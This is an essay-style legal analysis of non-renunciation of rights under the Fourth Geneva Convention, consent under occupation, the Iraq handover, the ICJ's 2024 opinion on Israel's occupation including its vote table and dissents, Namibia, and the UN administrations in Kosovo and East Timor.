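Most of the examples the delegates had in mind in 1949 concerned prisoners of war. Uhler, Coursier and colleagues (1958) recall in *The Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, the ICRC's original commentary, that several governments, particularly of occupied countries, had signed away some of their captured soldiers' protections. They usually presented this to the prisoners as an advantage. In November 1940, for instance, France's Vichy government agreed to replace the United States as the power that looked after French prisoners in Germany, so a government under German pressure became responsible for complaining to Germany on the prisoners' behalf. From 1943 some 200,000 of these prisoners became civilian workers. They gained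 wages and some freedom of movement, but lost their status as prisoners of war and with it the ban on war work.

Germany also recruited civilians in the countries it occupied and described many of them as volunteers. Fritz Sauckel, who ran the programme, told a meeting in March 1944 that fewer than 200,000 of the five million foreign workers in Germany had come voluntarily. Elsewhere, local authorities under pressure banned humanitarian organisations or tolerated deportations. Occupying powers set up new governments or announced annexations, then treated the inhabitants as if the law of occupation no longer covered them.

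Some government experts objected in 1947 that a ban on such agreements would restrict state sovereignty too far, and that it would often be hard to tell whether an agreement was in people's interests. The final wording of Article 7 partly addresses the second objection. Suppose two states agree that internees will get more food but no visits from neutral inspectors. Nobody can be certain whether the internees will be better off overall, but Article 7 forbids the agreement because it restricts their right to visits under the Convention.

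The ICRC had proposed that Article 8 forbid only renunciation under coercion. The delegates removed that condition, so even a voluntary renunciation has no effect. Cerone (2017), in *Expert Opinion on the Non-Renunciation of Rights Under International Humanitarian Law*, calls the rights "unwaivable" rather than inalienable, because the Convention lets an occupant suspend some of them, such as a suspected spy's right to communicate with the outside world.

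Article 47 prevents an occupant's changes to institutions from reducing anyone's protection. The conservation principle, not Article 47, governs whether the occupant may make those changes. One legal study therefore lists the article among *Clauses without independent normative content*. The experts of 1947 wanted it to say "alleged annexation", so that nobody could read it as accepting annexation in wartime. The delegates thought the worry unfounded and kept "annexation".

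### Why a signature proves little

Norway's delegate made the main argument for an absolute rule. If the treaty had banned only forced renunciations, someone would have had to prove that force was used. The detaining state would say that the prisoners had agreed freely, and the prisoners, who were still in its custody, might confirm it.

A signed waiver doesn't reliably show that an internee wants to give up a right, because he may have signed out of fear. Suppose that 20 of 100 internees really want to give up a right, and 19 of them sign. If 72 of the other 80 also sign because they are afraid of losing food or privileges, only 21 per cent of the 91 signatures are sincere. That is almost the same as the 20 per cent of all internees who want to give up the right, so a signature is almost worthless as evidence. If only four of the 80 had signed from fear, 83 per cent of the signatures would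 be sincere. An outsider usually can't tell how many people signed from fear, and so can't tell how reliable the signatures are. The same problem arises wherever the party asking for consent also controls what happens to people who refuse. It could arise with an AI company's terms of service if nobody can manage without the product.

The problem is worse in international law because there are few courts that a state must obey. Cerone points out that states mostly interpret their own obligations, so in practice a state accused of coercion would often decide for itself whether it had coerced anyone.

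Israel's Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 2005, in a case about the army's "early warning" procedure. Soldiers who wanted to arrest a suspect would have a local Palestinian go to the house first and warn the people inside. The court held that a neighbour's consent made no difference, even if he sincerely wanted to help and the procedure could save lives, including those of the suspect's family. Article 8 did not let him waive his protection, and it was hard to know whether he had agreed freely or because of "overt or subtle pressure".

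### Rules that depend on what people want

Some of the Convention's rules do depend on consent. Article 49 forbids "forcible" transfers, because the delegates thought members of a persecuted minority might want to leave. A person who really chooses to go has therefore not renounced any right.

Courts have set a high standard for such a choice. In the Krnojelac case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered 35 non-Serb detainees whose captors had taken them out of a prison in prisoner exchanges. Witnesses said that prisoners had welcomed the exchanges and that some had asked for them. The trial judges treated this as consent, but the appeal judges reversed them because beatings and fear in the prison had left the men without a "genuine choice". Cerone would ask who first suggested the move, what the person knew, whether the occupant had made staying harder, and whether a neutral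 body had checked. An occupant that cuts off a village's water and then offers buses fails this test, even if every family accepts.

A prisoner of war who refuses to go home is a harder case, because the Third Geneva Convention requires his captors to send him back when the fighting ends. The ICRC's 1960 commentary on the convention allowed an exception if the prisoner objects and has serious reasons to fear persecution. Cerone treats the refusal as evidence of the danger and not as a waiver, so captors may not encourage it with propaganda. He is similarly cautious about hunger strikers. A state owes its detainees medical care, but force-feeding a man against his informed wishes is arguably not medical care.

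### The charge of paternalism

Some delegates in 1949 asked whether a treaty to protect individuals should go so far as to deny them liberty. People under occupation have already lost their say over who governs them, and Article 8 also denies them the choice to give up their rights under the treaty. The 1958 commentary justifies this on the ground that people in enemy hands are not independent enough to understand what they would be giving up. Governments once used much the same argument to deny servants the vote, claiming that dependent people had no will of their own.

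The rule also prevents bargains that could help the people it protects. Suppose an internee has a sick child, and the camp's commandant would release him next week if he gave up his right to complain about his treatment. Under Article 8, the internee's promise would not bind him. A commandant who knows this has no reason to make the offer, so the internee stays in the camp.

This example is weaker than it looks, because the Convention already requires an occupant to release an internee once the reasons for holding him no longer exist. If the occupant can safely release him in return for his silence, it probably has to release him anyway. Anyone who controls another person's food and freedom can withhold something they already owe that person, then offer it as a "benefit".

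The rule also allows agreements that give people more than the minimum protection, and Article 7 preserves these additions. In the Second World War, most warring states agreed to treat interned enemy civilians much the same as prisoners of war, although no treaty required it. Such agreements are harder to get in occupied territory. The 1958 commentary calls occupation "a one-way operation", since the occupied state seldom holds any of the occupant's land and so has little to offer in return.

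The rule stops some people who would still gain by trading a protection for something that nobody owes them. The delegates knew the rule could have "harsh" results, but accepted them because an exception for a few people would have exposed many more to pressure. Domestic law often makes the same choice, for example by not letting workers waive safety rules.

Cerone would reduce this drawback a little. Where a rule has two reasonable readings, he would choose the one that allows the benefit, provided the person clearly benefits and somebody can verify that the consent is free and informed. This is better than an open exception to Article 8 because the occupant still has to show that its conduct complies with the rule. The objection still has some force, but mostly where consent is easy to verify, which is rare under occupation.

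### The Oslo agreements

In 1993 and 1995 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) signed the Oslo agreements. These created the Palestinian Authority, which took over schools, health care and, in the cities, policing. The agreements left Jerusalem, the settlements, refugees and borders to a final accord that the two sides were supposed to reach within five years but never did.

Cerone argues that Article 8 does not apply to these agreements because it concerns what individuals may renounce. Articles 7 and 47 do apply. He would interpret each clause consistently with the Convention if possible, and treat it as void only if not. A clause that gives hospitals to the Authority can remain in force, but Israel must still ensure medical supplies as far as its means allow. A clause that permitted deportations would be void, and the Palestinians would not have to honour it.

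The International Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in 2024. According to Law for Palestine, it held that the agreements cannot detract from Israel's obligations under the international law that applies in the territory. Judge Sebutinde, who dissented, thought the two sides should resolve the conflict through negotiations in which the agreements were central. Negotiation may well be the best way to reach a settlement, but if an interim deal could suspend people's protections, the stronger side would gain by never finishing the talks.

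The West Bank quarries, which Israel's High Court allowed to keep operating partly because of the 1995 agreement, show a gap in the three articles. Articles 8 and 47 protect only rights under the Geneva Convention, and the usufruct rule comes from the Hague Regulations. Article 7 could close the gap. It also forbids agreements that "adversely affect the situation" of protected persons, which Cerone argues can include the loss of rights from other sources. The International Court of Justice's finding also covers such rights, since it was not limited to Israel's duties under the Convention.

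Another reason two parties cannot bargain these rules away is that others also have an interest in them. States owe some of their humanitarian duties to the international community as a whole, as EJIL:Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* notes. Cerone concludes that every state party to the Convention would have to agree to change Article 7 or 47.

### The handover in Iraq

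On 28 June 2004 the Coalition Provisional Authority transferred power to an Interim Government under Iyad Allawi, and the American-led force stayed. In a letter of 5 June to the president of the Security Council, written while Iraq was still under occupation, Allawi had asked the force to stay. Three days later the Council adopted Resolution 1546, which recognised his request and the importance of "the consent of the sovereign Government of Iraq" (ICRC's *Iraq, the End of Occupation* reproduces the passage). But no Iraqi had voted for Allawi's government, which had emerged from talks among American officials, a UN envoy and the Governing Council that the occupants had set up.

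Article 47 offers only limited protection. While an occupation lasts, a friendly local government cannot release the occupant from any duty under the Convention. But if that government is independent and validly invites the troops to stay, the occupation ends, and so do nearly all of the occupant's duties. An occupant therefore has more to gain from a general invitation to stay than from waivers of specific duties.

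Whether a handover of power ends an occupation depends on whether the new government is really independent. According to the ICRC's *Occupation and international humanitarian law* (2004), a handover normally ends an occupation if it restores "the full and free exercise of sovereignty" and the new government accepts the foreign troops' continued presence. The law of occupation applies again if those troops regain control without local consent.

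Oxford Analytica's *IRAQ* reported that the Interim Government could restrict the force's operations or end its UN mandate early. But Dodge (2004), in *A sovereign Iraq?*, considered international legal sovereignty the easy part and thought the government's ability to rule its population was "a long way off". A government that might fall without foreign troops could hardly risk expelling them. The American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, also wrote in a letter attached to the resolution that the force would intern people for "imperative reasons of security", the phrase the Convention uses for an occupant's power of internment. The occupants thus kept one of their strongest powers over Iraq's people after handing over the duty to run the country.

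*The End of Occupation* (2005) asks whether an occupation can end at a single moment while the foreign army remains. The occupation of Iraq is better understood as ending gradually. Allawi's letter was weak evidence of what Iraqis wanted. Iraq held elections in January 2005, and later governments renewed the invitation. In 2008 Iraq's parliament approved an agreement that set a deadline for withdrawal, and the last American troops covered by it left in December 2011. These later decisions are much better evidence of consent, but they do not show that Allawi could have refused in June 2004. People the occupants had already detained kept the Convention's protection until their release, whether or not the occupation had ended.

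### Judging an agreement signed under control

Suppose an occupant and a town council sign an agreement. Under its terms, the council will take over the clinics, and the occupant will pay for a generator. Neutral inspectors will no longer visit detainees from the town. Twenty families will move to another district, and the occupant's army will demolish their houses.

A clause that takes away any of the townspeople's protections under the Convention is void, no matter who signed it or how willingly. The clause on inspectors does this, so it is void. The clauses on the clinics and the generator can stand, as long as the occupant does not treat them as ending its own duty to provide health care.

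Consent still matters for the families' move, so the next step is to find out who gave it. The council cannot consent for the families, especially if the occupant appointed its members or can dismiss them. Each family has to decide for itself, preferably in an interview with a neutral organisation and with no soldiers present.

Residents' alternatives matter as much as their answers. A family's agreement means something if the family could refuse and still keep its house, water and permits. It probably does not if the army closed the only road to the family's street a month before the talks. Similarly, if an occupant offers clinics a generator that they need only because it stopped their fuel, the offer is not a concession.

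Finally, it matters whether the families can change their minds. A family that moves for a trial period and keeps its house can go back if it was misled or frightened. Once the army has demolished the house, a mistake about consent is permanent, so demolition should require much stronger evidence of consent than a trial move. If nobody can get that evidence while the army controls the town, the army should not demolish the houses.

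## Ending control after a long occupation

An occupant that respects every protection in the Fourth Geneva Convention still governs people who did not choose it, and neither the Convention nor the Hague Regulations set a date by which it must leave. The drafters expected occupations to be short, but some have lasted for decades.

### The one-year clause

The Convention's only time limit, in Article 6, applies to the occupant's duties, not to how long it may stay. The Convention ceases to apply in occupied territory "one year after the general close of military operations", as quoted in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists. After that, an occupant that still governs must obey only a shorter list of articles, which includes the bans on torture, hostage-taking, deportation and settlement and the rules on local law, but not the duties over food,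 hospitals and schools.

Read literally, the one-year clause gives the least protection to people who have lived under occupation the longest. An occupant would have to bring in food during the first months of an occupation, but after twenty years it would only have to let others bring it. The ICRC thinks the one-year period will rarely begin, since occupations usually involve continuing military operations. Additional Protocol I dropped the limit in 1977, but it does not bind Israel.

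In its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the West Bank, the International Court of Justice read the clause literally. It took a different view in its opinion of 19 July 2024, which Becker (2025) reprints in *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Isr.* The negotiating records showed that the delegates of 1949 expected local authorities to be running most of the government again within a year. Where that has not happened, the court held, all of the occupant's duties under the Convention continue. This reading fits the Convention's purpose better than it fits the wording, because the shorter list of duties exists for occupants that are still governing after a year, and the court's reading leaves that list with little effect.

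### The questions put to the court

On 30 December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 87 to 26, with 53 abstentions, to request the 2024 opinion, according to UNRIC's *International justice*. The Assembly first asked about the legal consequences of Israel's "prolonged occupation, settlement and annexation" of the Palestinian territory and of its violation of the Palestinians' right to self-determination. It then asked how Israel's practices affected "the legal status of the occupation", and what legal consequences that status had for other states and the UN.

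The first question was worded as if Israel was breaking the law, and the judges said they would check this for themselves. Israel sent a brief written statement but did not attend the hearings in February 2024, where the Netherlands told the court that a state may lawfully occupy territory in self-defence after an armed attack.

### From a long occupation to an unlawful presence

The occupation had lasted 57 years, but the court held that length alone does not change an occupation's status under humanitarian law, which sets no such time limits. The passage of time neither releases an occupant from its duties nor adds to its powers. That weakens the argument, which Israel's High Court accepted in the quarries case, that a long occupation gives the occupant more freedom to develop the local economy.

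Other rules determine whether an occupant may be in the territory at all. The court reasoned that an occupation is a continuing use of force, so it must comply at all times with the law on the use of force. That law forbids states from acquiring territory by force for any reason. The occupant must also respect the inhabitants' right to self-determination.

The court then asked whether Israel was acquiring territory. It defined annexation as an occupying power's forcible acquisition of occupied land by making that land part of its own territory, which presupposes an intent to control it permanently. A state can annex land openly, as Israel did with a 1980 law that made East Jerusalem part of its capital. It can also annex land without declaring it, by taking practical steps that consolidate its permanent control.

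For the rest of the West Bank, the court inferred intent from what Israel had built and decided. Between November 2022 and October 2023, Israel advanced or approved about 24,300 homes in existing settlements, including about 9,670 in East Jerusalem. New roads joined the settlements to Israel and cut Palestinian areas off from each other. In its December 2022 programme, the government referred to applying sovereignty to the West Bank. The court concluded that Israel meant these measures to last indefinitely and be irreversible, and that they amounted to annexing "large parts" of the territory.

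On self-determination, the court found that Israel had broken up the Palestinians' territory, dispersed the population, taken their natural resources and obstructed their political and economic development. An occupant may not indefinitely leave a population in "a state of suspension and uncertainty" while absorbing parts of its land.

The court concluded that Israel had abused its position as an occupant for so long, through annexation and the denial of self-determination, that its continued presence was unlawful. This conclusion covered the whole territory, including Gaza, because the Palestinians are entitled to self-determination over all of it. Israel must still carry out an occupant's duties until it leaves.

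### Duties and votes

| Finding | Votes | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's continued presence is unlawful | 11–4 | Sebutinde, Tomka, Abraham, Aurescu |
| Israel must end its presence as rapidly as possible | 11–4 | The same four |
| Israel must stop new settlement at once and evacuate all settlers | 14–1 | Sebutinde |
| Israel must make reparation | 14–1 | Sebutinde |
| Other states must not recognise the situation or help maintain it | 12–3 | Sebutinde, Abraham, Aurescu |
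| International organisations must not recognise the situation | 12–3 | The same three |
| The UN should consider how to end the presence | 12–3 | The same three |

As reparation, Israel must return land and other property seized since 1967, take down the parts of the wall that stand in the territory, and let displaced Palestinians return to their homes. Where it cannot restore something, it must pay compensation. It must also repeal the laws that maintain the unlawful situation.

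Other states must distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings. They may not make treaties with Israel that purport to cover the territory, and they must avoid trade that could entrench Israel's presence there. The court did not tell them to end all economic relations with Israel, and Becker thinks it did little to clarify how far these duties go. The court left the practical arrangements for withdrawal to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

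### Whether abuse can make the presence unlawful

Judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham and Bogdan Aurescu voted against the finding that Israel's presence was unlawful. They agreed with much of what led up to it, including that the settlements were illegal and that Israel was gradually absorbing most of Area C. But they thought the court had confused the law of occupation, which governs how an occupant behaves, with the law on the use of force, which determines whether it may be there. In their view, a state that annexes occupied land must undo the annexation, after which it is an ordinary occupant again. They added that every occupation restricts self-determination while it lasts, so the restriction alone cannot make an occupation illegal.

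Their concern is reasonable. If any serious breach made an occupation unlawful, a complaint about conditions in a military prison would turn into a dispute about whether the army could stay in the country.

Judges Georg Nolte and Sarah Cleveland voted with the majority even though they kept the two bodies of law separate. They accepted that an occupant acting in self-defence can violate humanitarian law, even in ways that infringe self-determination, without losing its right to be present. Annexation is different because it changes the purpose of the force, and self-defence can justify holding land temporarily but never keeping it. Once an occupation becomes "a vehicle for achieving annexation", they argued, the occupant can no longer rely on self-defence.

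Suppose an army seizes a ridge from which an enemy has been shelling its towns. If its soldiers beat prisoners, the army must stop the beatings but may keep holding the ridge. If its government then settles farmers on the ridge, registers the land in their names and declares it part of the homeland, the government is holding the ridge partly to keep it permanently. The three dissenters would require the government to remove the farmers and cancel the declaration, while Nolte and Cleveland would also require it to withdraw the army.

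Nolte and Cleveland have the better argument, because they supply the step that the dissenters found missing from the court's reasoning. Their argument is less satisfying when an occupant wants both to keep the ridge and to prevent shelling that really would resume if it left. A government that gave up its claim to the ridge and was still attacked from it would have a much stronger case for keeping some soldiers there.

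The reasoning is also weaker for Gaza. Israel removed its settlements there in 2005, and the joint opinion objected that nothing showed that Israel intended to annex the strip. The court's finding on annexation therefore does little to explain why Israel's presence in Gaza was unlawful. Its finding on self-determination explains more, because Israel's restrictions on movement separated Gaza's people from other Palestinians.

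Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf would have gone further than the majority and treated the length of the occupation as a separate ground of illegality. He argued that an indefinite occupation resembles colonial rule or conquest, and that after half a century Israel could no longer show the necessity and proportionality that self-defence requires.

Marco Longobardo, a lawyer at the University of Westminster, agrees with the court's result but not its reasoning. In *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel*, Longobardo (2025) argues that the judges should first have decided whether Israel acted in self-defence in the Six-Day War of 1967. A state that occupies part of its neighbour without a valid justification, even for a single day, acts unlawfully, whatever it plans to do with the land. Judge Hilary Charlesworth thought the events of 1967 did not matter, because an occupant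 needs a legal basis that is valid today.

Because the court did not decide whether Israel's presence was lawful in 1967, it also left unclear when that presence became unlawful. The court wrote that Israel's abuses "render" the presence unlawful, which suggests a later date, yet it ordered the return of property taken since 1967. Much of that order could rest on the law of occupation, which prohibited confiscating private land from the first day, whether or not the presence itself was lawful.

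### Israel's security claims

The court held that security concerns cannot override the ban on acquiring territory by force, and said little else about them. The three judges who wrote the joint opinion criticised this heavily. For them, the main question was whether Israel could withdraw completely, without guarantees, and not expose itself to "substantial threats". They found it difficult to answer yes, because Hamas controlled Gaza after Israel withdrew from it and rejects Israel's existence.

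Under Charlesworth's stricter test, a security concern justifies an occupation only if it amounts to a ground for using force under international law, such as self-defence. Self-defence normally requires an armed attack, and the occupation must be a necessary and proportionate response to it. She accepted that the threats to Israel might be real, but not every threat is an armed attack.

If an occupant may wait for security guarantees before withdrawing, it will usually decide for itself whether they are good enough. A single armed group can then prolong the occupation for millions of people who have no control over that group. If the occupant must withdraw regardless of guarantees, it may have to hand territory to people who will attack it from there.

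The court's wording allows some options between these results. Some states wanted Israel to leave "immediately, totally and unconditionally", but the court chose "as rapidly as possible". Nolte and Cleveland took this to mean that the manner and timing of withdrawal could vary across the territory. On that reading, security can affect the order and speed of a withdrawal but cannot justify staying permanently. A state that has left also keeps its right of self-defence against attacks from the territory.

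### Judge Sebutinde's dissent

Vice-President Julia Sebutinde would have refused to give the opinion. She considered the questions one-sided and thought only negotiations could settle the conflict. The Security Council's Resolution 242 of 1967 had linked Israel's withdrawal to its neighbours' recognition of its right to live in peace within secure borders. In her view, ordering one side to leave broke that link.

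She also questioned whether the land was foreign to Israel. Under the principle of *uti possidetis juris*, a new state inherits the administrative borders of the territory it emerges from. Israel was the only state to emerge when Britain gave up its mandate over Palestine in 1948. Sebutinde concluded that Israel would therefore hold title to the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza, except for any land it had since given up.

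The other fourteen judges treated the West Bank as occupied. The principle works best where one new state replaces one colony, and it poorly fits a territory that two peoples claimed and the UN had just proposed to divide. The court declined to rule on historical claims.

Sebutinde also argued that no rule makes a lawful occupation unlawful because it has lasted a long time. *JUSTICE* makes the same point, but the majority did not rely on time alone. She added that the court had not called the occupation illegal in 2004, but Longobardo notes that the General Assembly had not asked about the occupation as a whole that year.

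Her warning about the consequences of withdrawal is harder to dismiss. Israel left Gaza in 2005 without obtaining guarantees, and she called the results disastrous for Israel. She feared that Hamas or a similar group would take control if Israel left the West Bank in the same way. The majority did not explain how to prevent that.

### The deadline of September 2025

In September 2024 the General Assembly voted 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, to demand that Israel withdraw within twelve months. Al-Haq's *Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention* (2025) recounts that the Assembly also asked Switzerland, the official keeper of the Geneva Conventions, to call a meeting of the Fourth Convention's parties. Switzerland cancelled the meeting in March 2025 because the parties could not agree on a text.

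Israel did not comply, and the deadline passed in September 2025. That November the Security Council endorsed a plan for Gaza that tied the withdrawal of Israeli troops to demilitarisation and set no final date. The plan is closer to the joint opinion's view of security than to the Assembly's demand. A year later Israeli forces were still carrying out operations in Hebron, in the West Bank, and Israel still decided what could enter Gaza through its crossings.

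The Assembly can demand a withdrawal but has no way to enforce it. The opinion is not binding, although the duties it describes come from rules that bind states. Its practical effect therefore depends largely on what other governments stop buying, funding or recognising.

### South Africa's dismissal from Namibia

South Africa's rule over Namibia, then called South West Africa, is the one clear case in which the international community dismissed a trustee for breaching its duties. South African troops took the territory from Germany in 1915. The League of Nations later gave South Africa a mandate to govern it for the benefit of its inhabitants, a duty the League's Covenant called "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa extended apartheid to the territory, and after the League dissolved it refused to accept UN supervision.

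On 27 October 1966 the General Assembly ended the mandate by 114 votes to 2, but South Africa stayed. The Security Council declared its presence illegal in 1970, and in June 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that it had to withdraw its administration immediately. The court reasoned that a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims under the same arrangement. It told other states not to treat South Africa's rule as lawful, but made an exception for acts such as registering births and marriages, because ignoring those would have hurt the inhabitants.

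Although told to withdraw immediately, South Africa stayed for almost nineteen more years. The Security Council adopted a plan for UN-supervised elections in 1978, but South Africa delayed it for another decade. Britain, France and the United States vetoed mandatory economic sanctions in 1981. Meanwhile, South Africa was fighting Namibian guerrillas and had become involved in the war in neighbouring Angola. It agreed to leave in December 1988, as part of a settlement that also sent Cuban troops home from Angola. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, more than 23 years after the General Assembly had ended South Africa's mandate. South Africa kept Namibia's main port, Walvis Bay, until 1994.

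The 1966 vote to dismiss South Africa had some value. No other state recognised South Africa's title, and Namibians did eventually get the whole territory. But a legal ruling did not remove South Africa by itself, and more than two decades passed before the vote took effect.

Some states told the court in 2024 that Israel's case resembled South Africa's. The joint opinion rejected the comparison, partly because South Africa had held its power under a mandate that the General Assembly had ended. An occupant has no mandate to revoke. Sebutinde added that South Africa, unlike Israel, had no plausible claim to the land. These differences matter more for how a ruler loses its right to be there than for what it owes the inhabitants afterwards. On those obligations, the court relied directly on its 1971 opinion.

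### Signs that control is becoming permanent

An occupant that plans to stay will seldom say so. Most of the evidence in the 2024 opinion consisted of ordinary administrative decisions, and an observer can look for the same kinds of decisions elsewhere. Several of them can have innocent explanations, which the observer should check first.

| Sign | Example in the 2024 opinion | Innocent explanation to check |
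|---|---|---|
| The occupant moves its own civilians in | Incentives for Israelis and businesses to relocate | None, because the Convention forbids it |
| Its leaders claim the land | The 1980 law on Jerusalem | Campaign promises that no ministry acts on |
| Its own law follows its settlers | Civilian courts for settlers, military courts for Palestinians | None that depends on having settlers there |
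| Civilian ministers take over from the army | Transfer of planning powers in the West Bank in 2023 | Civilian experts who still answer to the military commander |
| Infrastructure joins the territory to the occupant's own | One public transport network for all of Jerusalem | Supply routes or pipes that also serve local people |
| The occupant rewrites land records | Registration of titles in East Jerusalem from 2018 | Repair of damaged records under local law |
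| Local people cannot build | A total ban in 70 per cent of Area C | A small closed zone around a base, with an end date |

Formal claims to the land are the clearest sign that an occupier intends to stay, but they may come late or never. How hard a measure is to reverse is often better evidence. Soldiers can remove a checkpoint in an afternoon, but a town of 5,000 homes has voters, mortgages and schools, which all make a later government less willing to leave. A single road proves little, but a road, a new land register and a housing subsidy that all serve the same settlement are hard to explain as temporary.

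An observer should also ask the occupant what would have to happen for it to leave. An army that is staying for its security should be able to name the threat and describe what would end it. If it cannot, or if it adds a new condition whenever the inhabitants meet the old one, its stay is probably not temporary.

These signs can appear very early. In September 1967, three months after the Six-Day War, the legal adviser to Israel's foreign ministry, Theodor Meron, warned his government that civilian settlements in the West Bank would violate the Fourth Geneva Convention. He added that others would see settlements in the Etzion area, south of Jerusalem, as evidence of an intent to annex it.

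## Governing with full powers under a UN mandate

In 1999 the Security Council twice set up a foreign administration to build new institutions and then hand them over to local people. The conservation principle normally bars an occupant from creating them.

### How two resolutions became governments

In both cases the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it take binding measures without the agreement of the state concerned. Under Resolution 1244, as quoted in Wagner (2000), the mission in Kosovo was to allow the people substantial autonomy and create provisional institutions of democratic self-government. The resolution listed the mission's tasks but did not specify who would make the laws. Resolution 1272, by contrast, gave UNTAET, the new mission in East Timor, all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of justice, according to the preamble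 to UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999).

In Kosovo, the UN Special Representative defined his own powers. On 25 July 1999 Bernard Kouchner, a former French minister, signed UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999), the first law of the UN mission there. It gave the mission all legislative and executive authority, including the administration of the courts, and made him the person who exercised it. He could appoint or remove any civil servant or judge. New regulations needed only his approval and signature. UNMIK published them in Albanian, Serbian and English, and the English text prevailed if the versions differed. Kouchner backdated the regulation to 10 June, the date of the Security Council's resolution.

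The regulation kept the laws that had applied before NATO's bombing began, unless they conflicted with human rights standards, the mission's mandate or any UNMIK regulation. Kouchner could change a law simply by issuing a regulation, whereas an occupant may do so only for certain permitted reasons. In December 1999 he replaced most of the recent Serbian law with the law in force in March 1989, because Albanian judges refused to apply statutes passed after Serbia revoked Kosovo's autonomy.

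Sérgio Vieira de Mello, who headed the mission in East Timor, took much the same powers on 27 November 1999. He could hire and dismiss anyone in the civil administration, according to *UN sets up Timor administration* (Lane, 1999). The mission also took charge of the Indonesian state's property and any property abandoned since the vote of 30 August.

Each Special Representative answered to the Secretary-General, who answered to the Security Council. The Council often learned of new laws only after they had taken effect. In December 1999, the Secretary-General sent the Council 16 new Kosovo regulations "for information" in an addendum to the United Nations' *Rapport du Secrétaire général sur la Mission d'administration intérimaire des Nations Unies* (1999). The Council could have changed the mandate, but no regulation needed its approval. In January 2000, UNMIK began sharing administrative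 management with Kosovo's political leaders. Under the regulation that arranged this (UNMIK 2000), the Special Representative kept legislative and executive authority, which in practice included the power to dismiss officials and annul laws.

### Occupants and UN administrators compared

Lawyers disagree about how many UN missions count as territorial administration. The narrowest definition in Sicilianos (2019), *L'administration territoriale par les Nations Unies*, requires an international organisation to take a state's place in governing a territory that is not itself a state. The UN missions in Kosovo and East Timor meet even this definition.

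| | Occupant | UN missions in Kosovo and East Timor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Actual control of the territory | A Security Council resolution, with the agreement of the states concerned |
| Freedom to reform | Must keep local law unless it has a permitted reason to change it | Could replace any law that obstructed the mandate |
| Duration | Temporary, but with no fixed limit | Kosovo: 12 months, then until the Council decides otherwise. East Timor: until January 2001, later extended to independence |
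| Self-interest | May protect its own army first and charge the inhabitants for part of its upkeep | No claim of its own to the territory, though states behind the mission had interests there |
| Answerability | To other states, sometimes to its own courts, and rarely to an international court | To the Secretary-General and the Council |

The Kosovo mission's time limit is weaker than it looks because the mission continues until the Security Council votes to end it, and any of the five permanent members can veto that decision. In East Timor, by contrast, the mandate would lapse unless the Council renewed it.

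UN administrations differ most from occupants in their power to reform institutions. In *Transformative occupation and the unilateralist impulse*, Fox (2012) argues that claims that the conservation principle died after Iraq were overstated, because states have mostly rebuilt other countries' institutions collectively and the principle still restrains an occupant acting alone. This division is sensible because an occupant acting alone decides for itself whether its reforms are justified. A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto, although the territory's inhabitants have no vote.

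The American lawyer Steven Ratner says in *Administration of Territories by the United Nations* that occupation and UN administration have "much more in common than we care to admit". In *Foreign Occupation and International Territorial Administration*, Ratner (2005) argues that the stigma of occupation has led people to assume that UN missions operate under different norms. Both kinds of administrator have to reconcile humanitarian law, human rights law, local law and any international mandate. Both also use force against inhabitants who resist their presence, and then have to defend that force to people inside and outside the territory.

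A person detained by foreign soldiers, for example, needs to know why they are being held, for how long and who will review the decision, whichever force the soldiers belong to. Ratner noted in a background paper for the ICRC's expert meetings that KFOR, the NATO-led force in Kosovo, drew on humanitarian law for its detention policy. KFOR did not accept that occupation law bound it.

Two of the ICRC's experts thought occupation law could never bind a UN administration, because such an administration gets its authority from the Security Council and aims to transform the territory. Most of the others disagreed, since an occupant's motives do not affect whether the law applies. They all accepted a "default rule" under which a Chapter VII mandate comes first, but no mandate is detailed enough to cover everything an administrator does. Human rights law fills the gaps if the sovereign has consented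 to the mission, and occupation law fills them if it has not, provided the mission has effective control. The majority also held that only the legitimate sovereign can give this consent, because otherwise an occupant could free its successor from occupation law by inviting it in.

The experts agreed less on what happens when a mandate conflicts with occupation law. Ratner thought the administrator should follow the mandate if the two clearly conflict, even if the Council never mentions occupation law. Sassòli took the same position as on Iraq, that the Council must be explicit. Some experts also worried that a mission applying occupation law by choice would claim an occupant's powers, such as internment, without accepting the duties.

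Ratner's comparison is convincing for policing, detention and public property, where occupants and UN missions do much the same work. It is less convincing for reform, because the Council can authorise changes that an occupant may not make. But this difference strengthens the case for supervising UN missions, because an administrator who may rewrite the legal order can do more lasting damage than one who must preserve it. The UN's legal immunity also left the inhabitants with few ways to challenge its decisions.

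### Whether full powers build working states

The practical argument for such powers is that a collapsed state needs somebody able to make decisions. In 2004 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin argued for "neotrusteeship", in which foreign states and organisations take over much of a weak state's government and economy but aim to leave as soon as they can. They thought a lead state should coordinate this because the UN was badly suited to doing so.

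*State-building through neotrusteeship* (Howard, 2013) tested three claims from an earlier article: that neotrusteeship is the most effective remedy for weak states, that it fails when the UN leads, and that it succeeds when interested neighbours lead. The study compared Kosovo with East Timor up to 2013, using a "most similar" design, which pairs cases that are alike in many ways so that the remaining differences can help explain their different results. Both territories were small and poor, and both had sought to secede. In 1999, both suffered mass displacement before a non-UN force stopped the violence and a UN mission took over the government.

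Howard judged that by 2013 East Timor was succeeding and Kosovo was failing, although Kosovo had seemed to have the better prospects. Kosovo had a more educated population, better infrastructure and about $14.2 billion in foreign assistance, against $5.3 billion for East Timor. But Kosovo's unemployment had stayed above 40 per cent for more than ten years, and organised crime and corruption had spread. East Timor's economy had grown by more than 10 per cent a year for five years.

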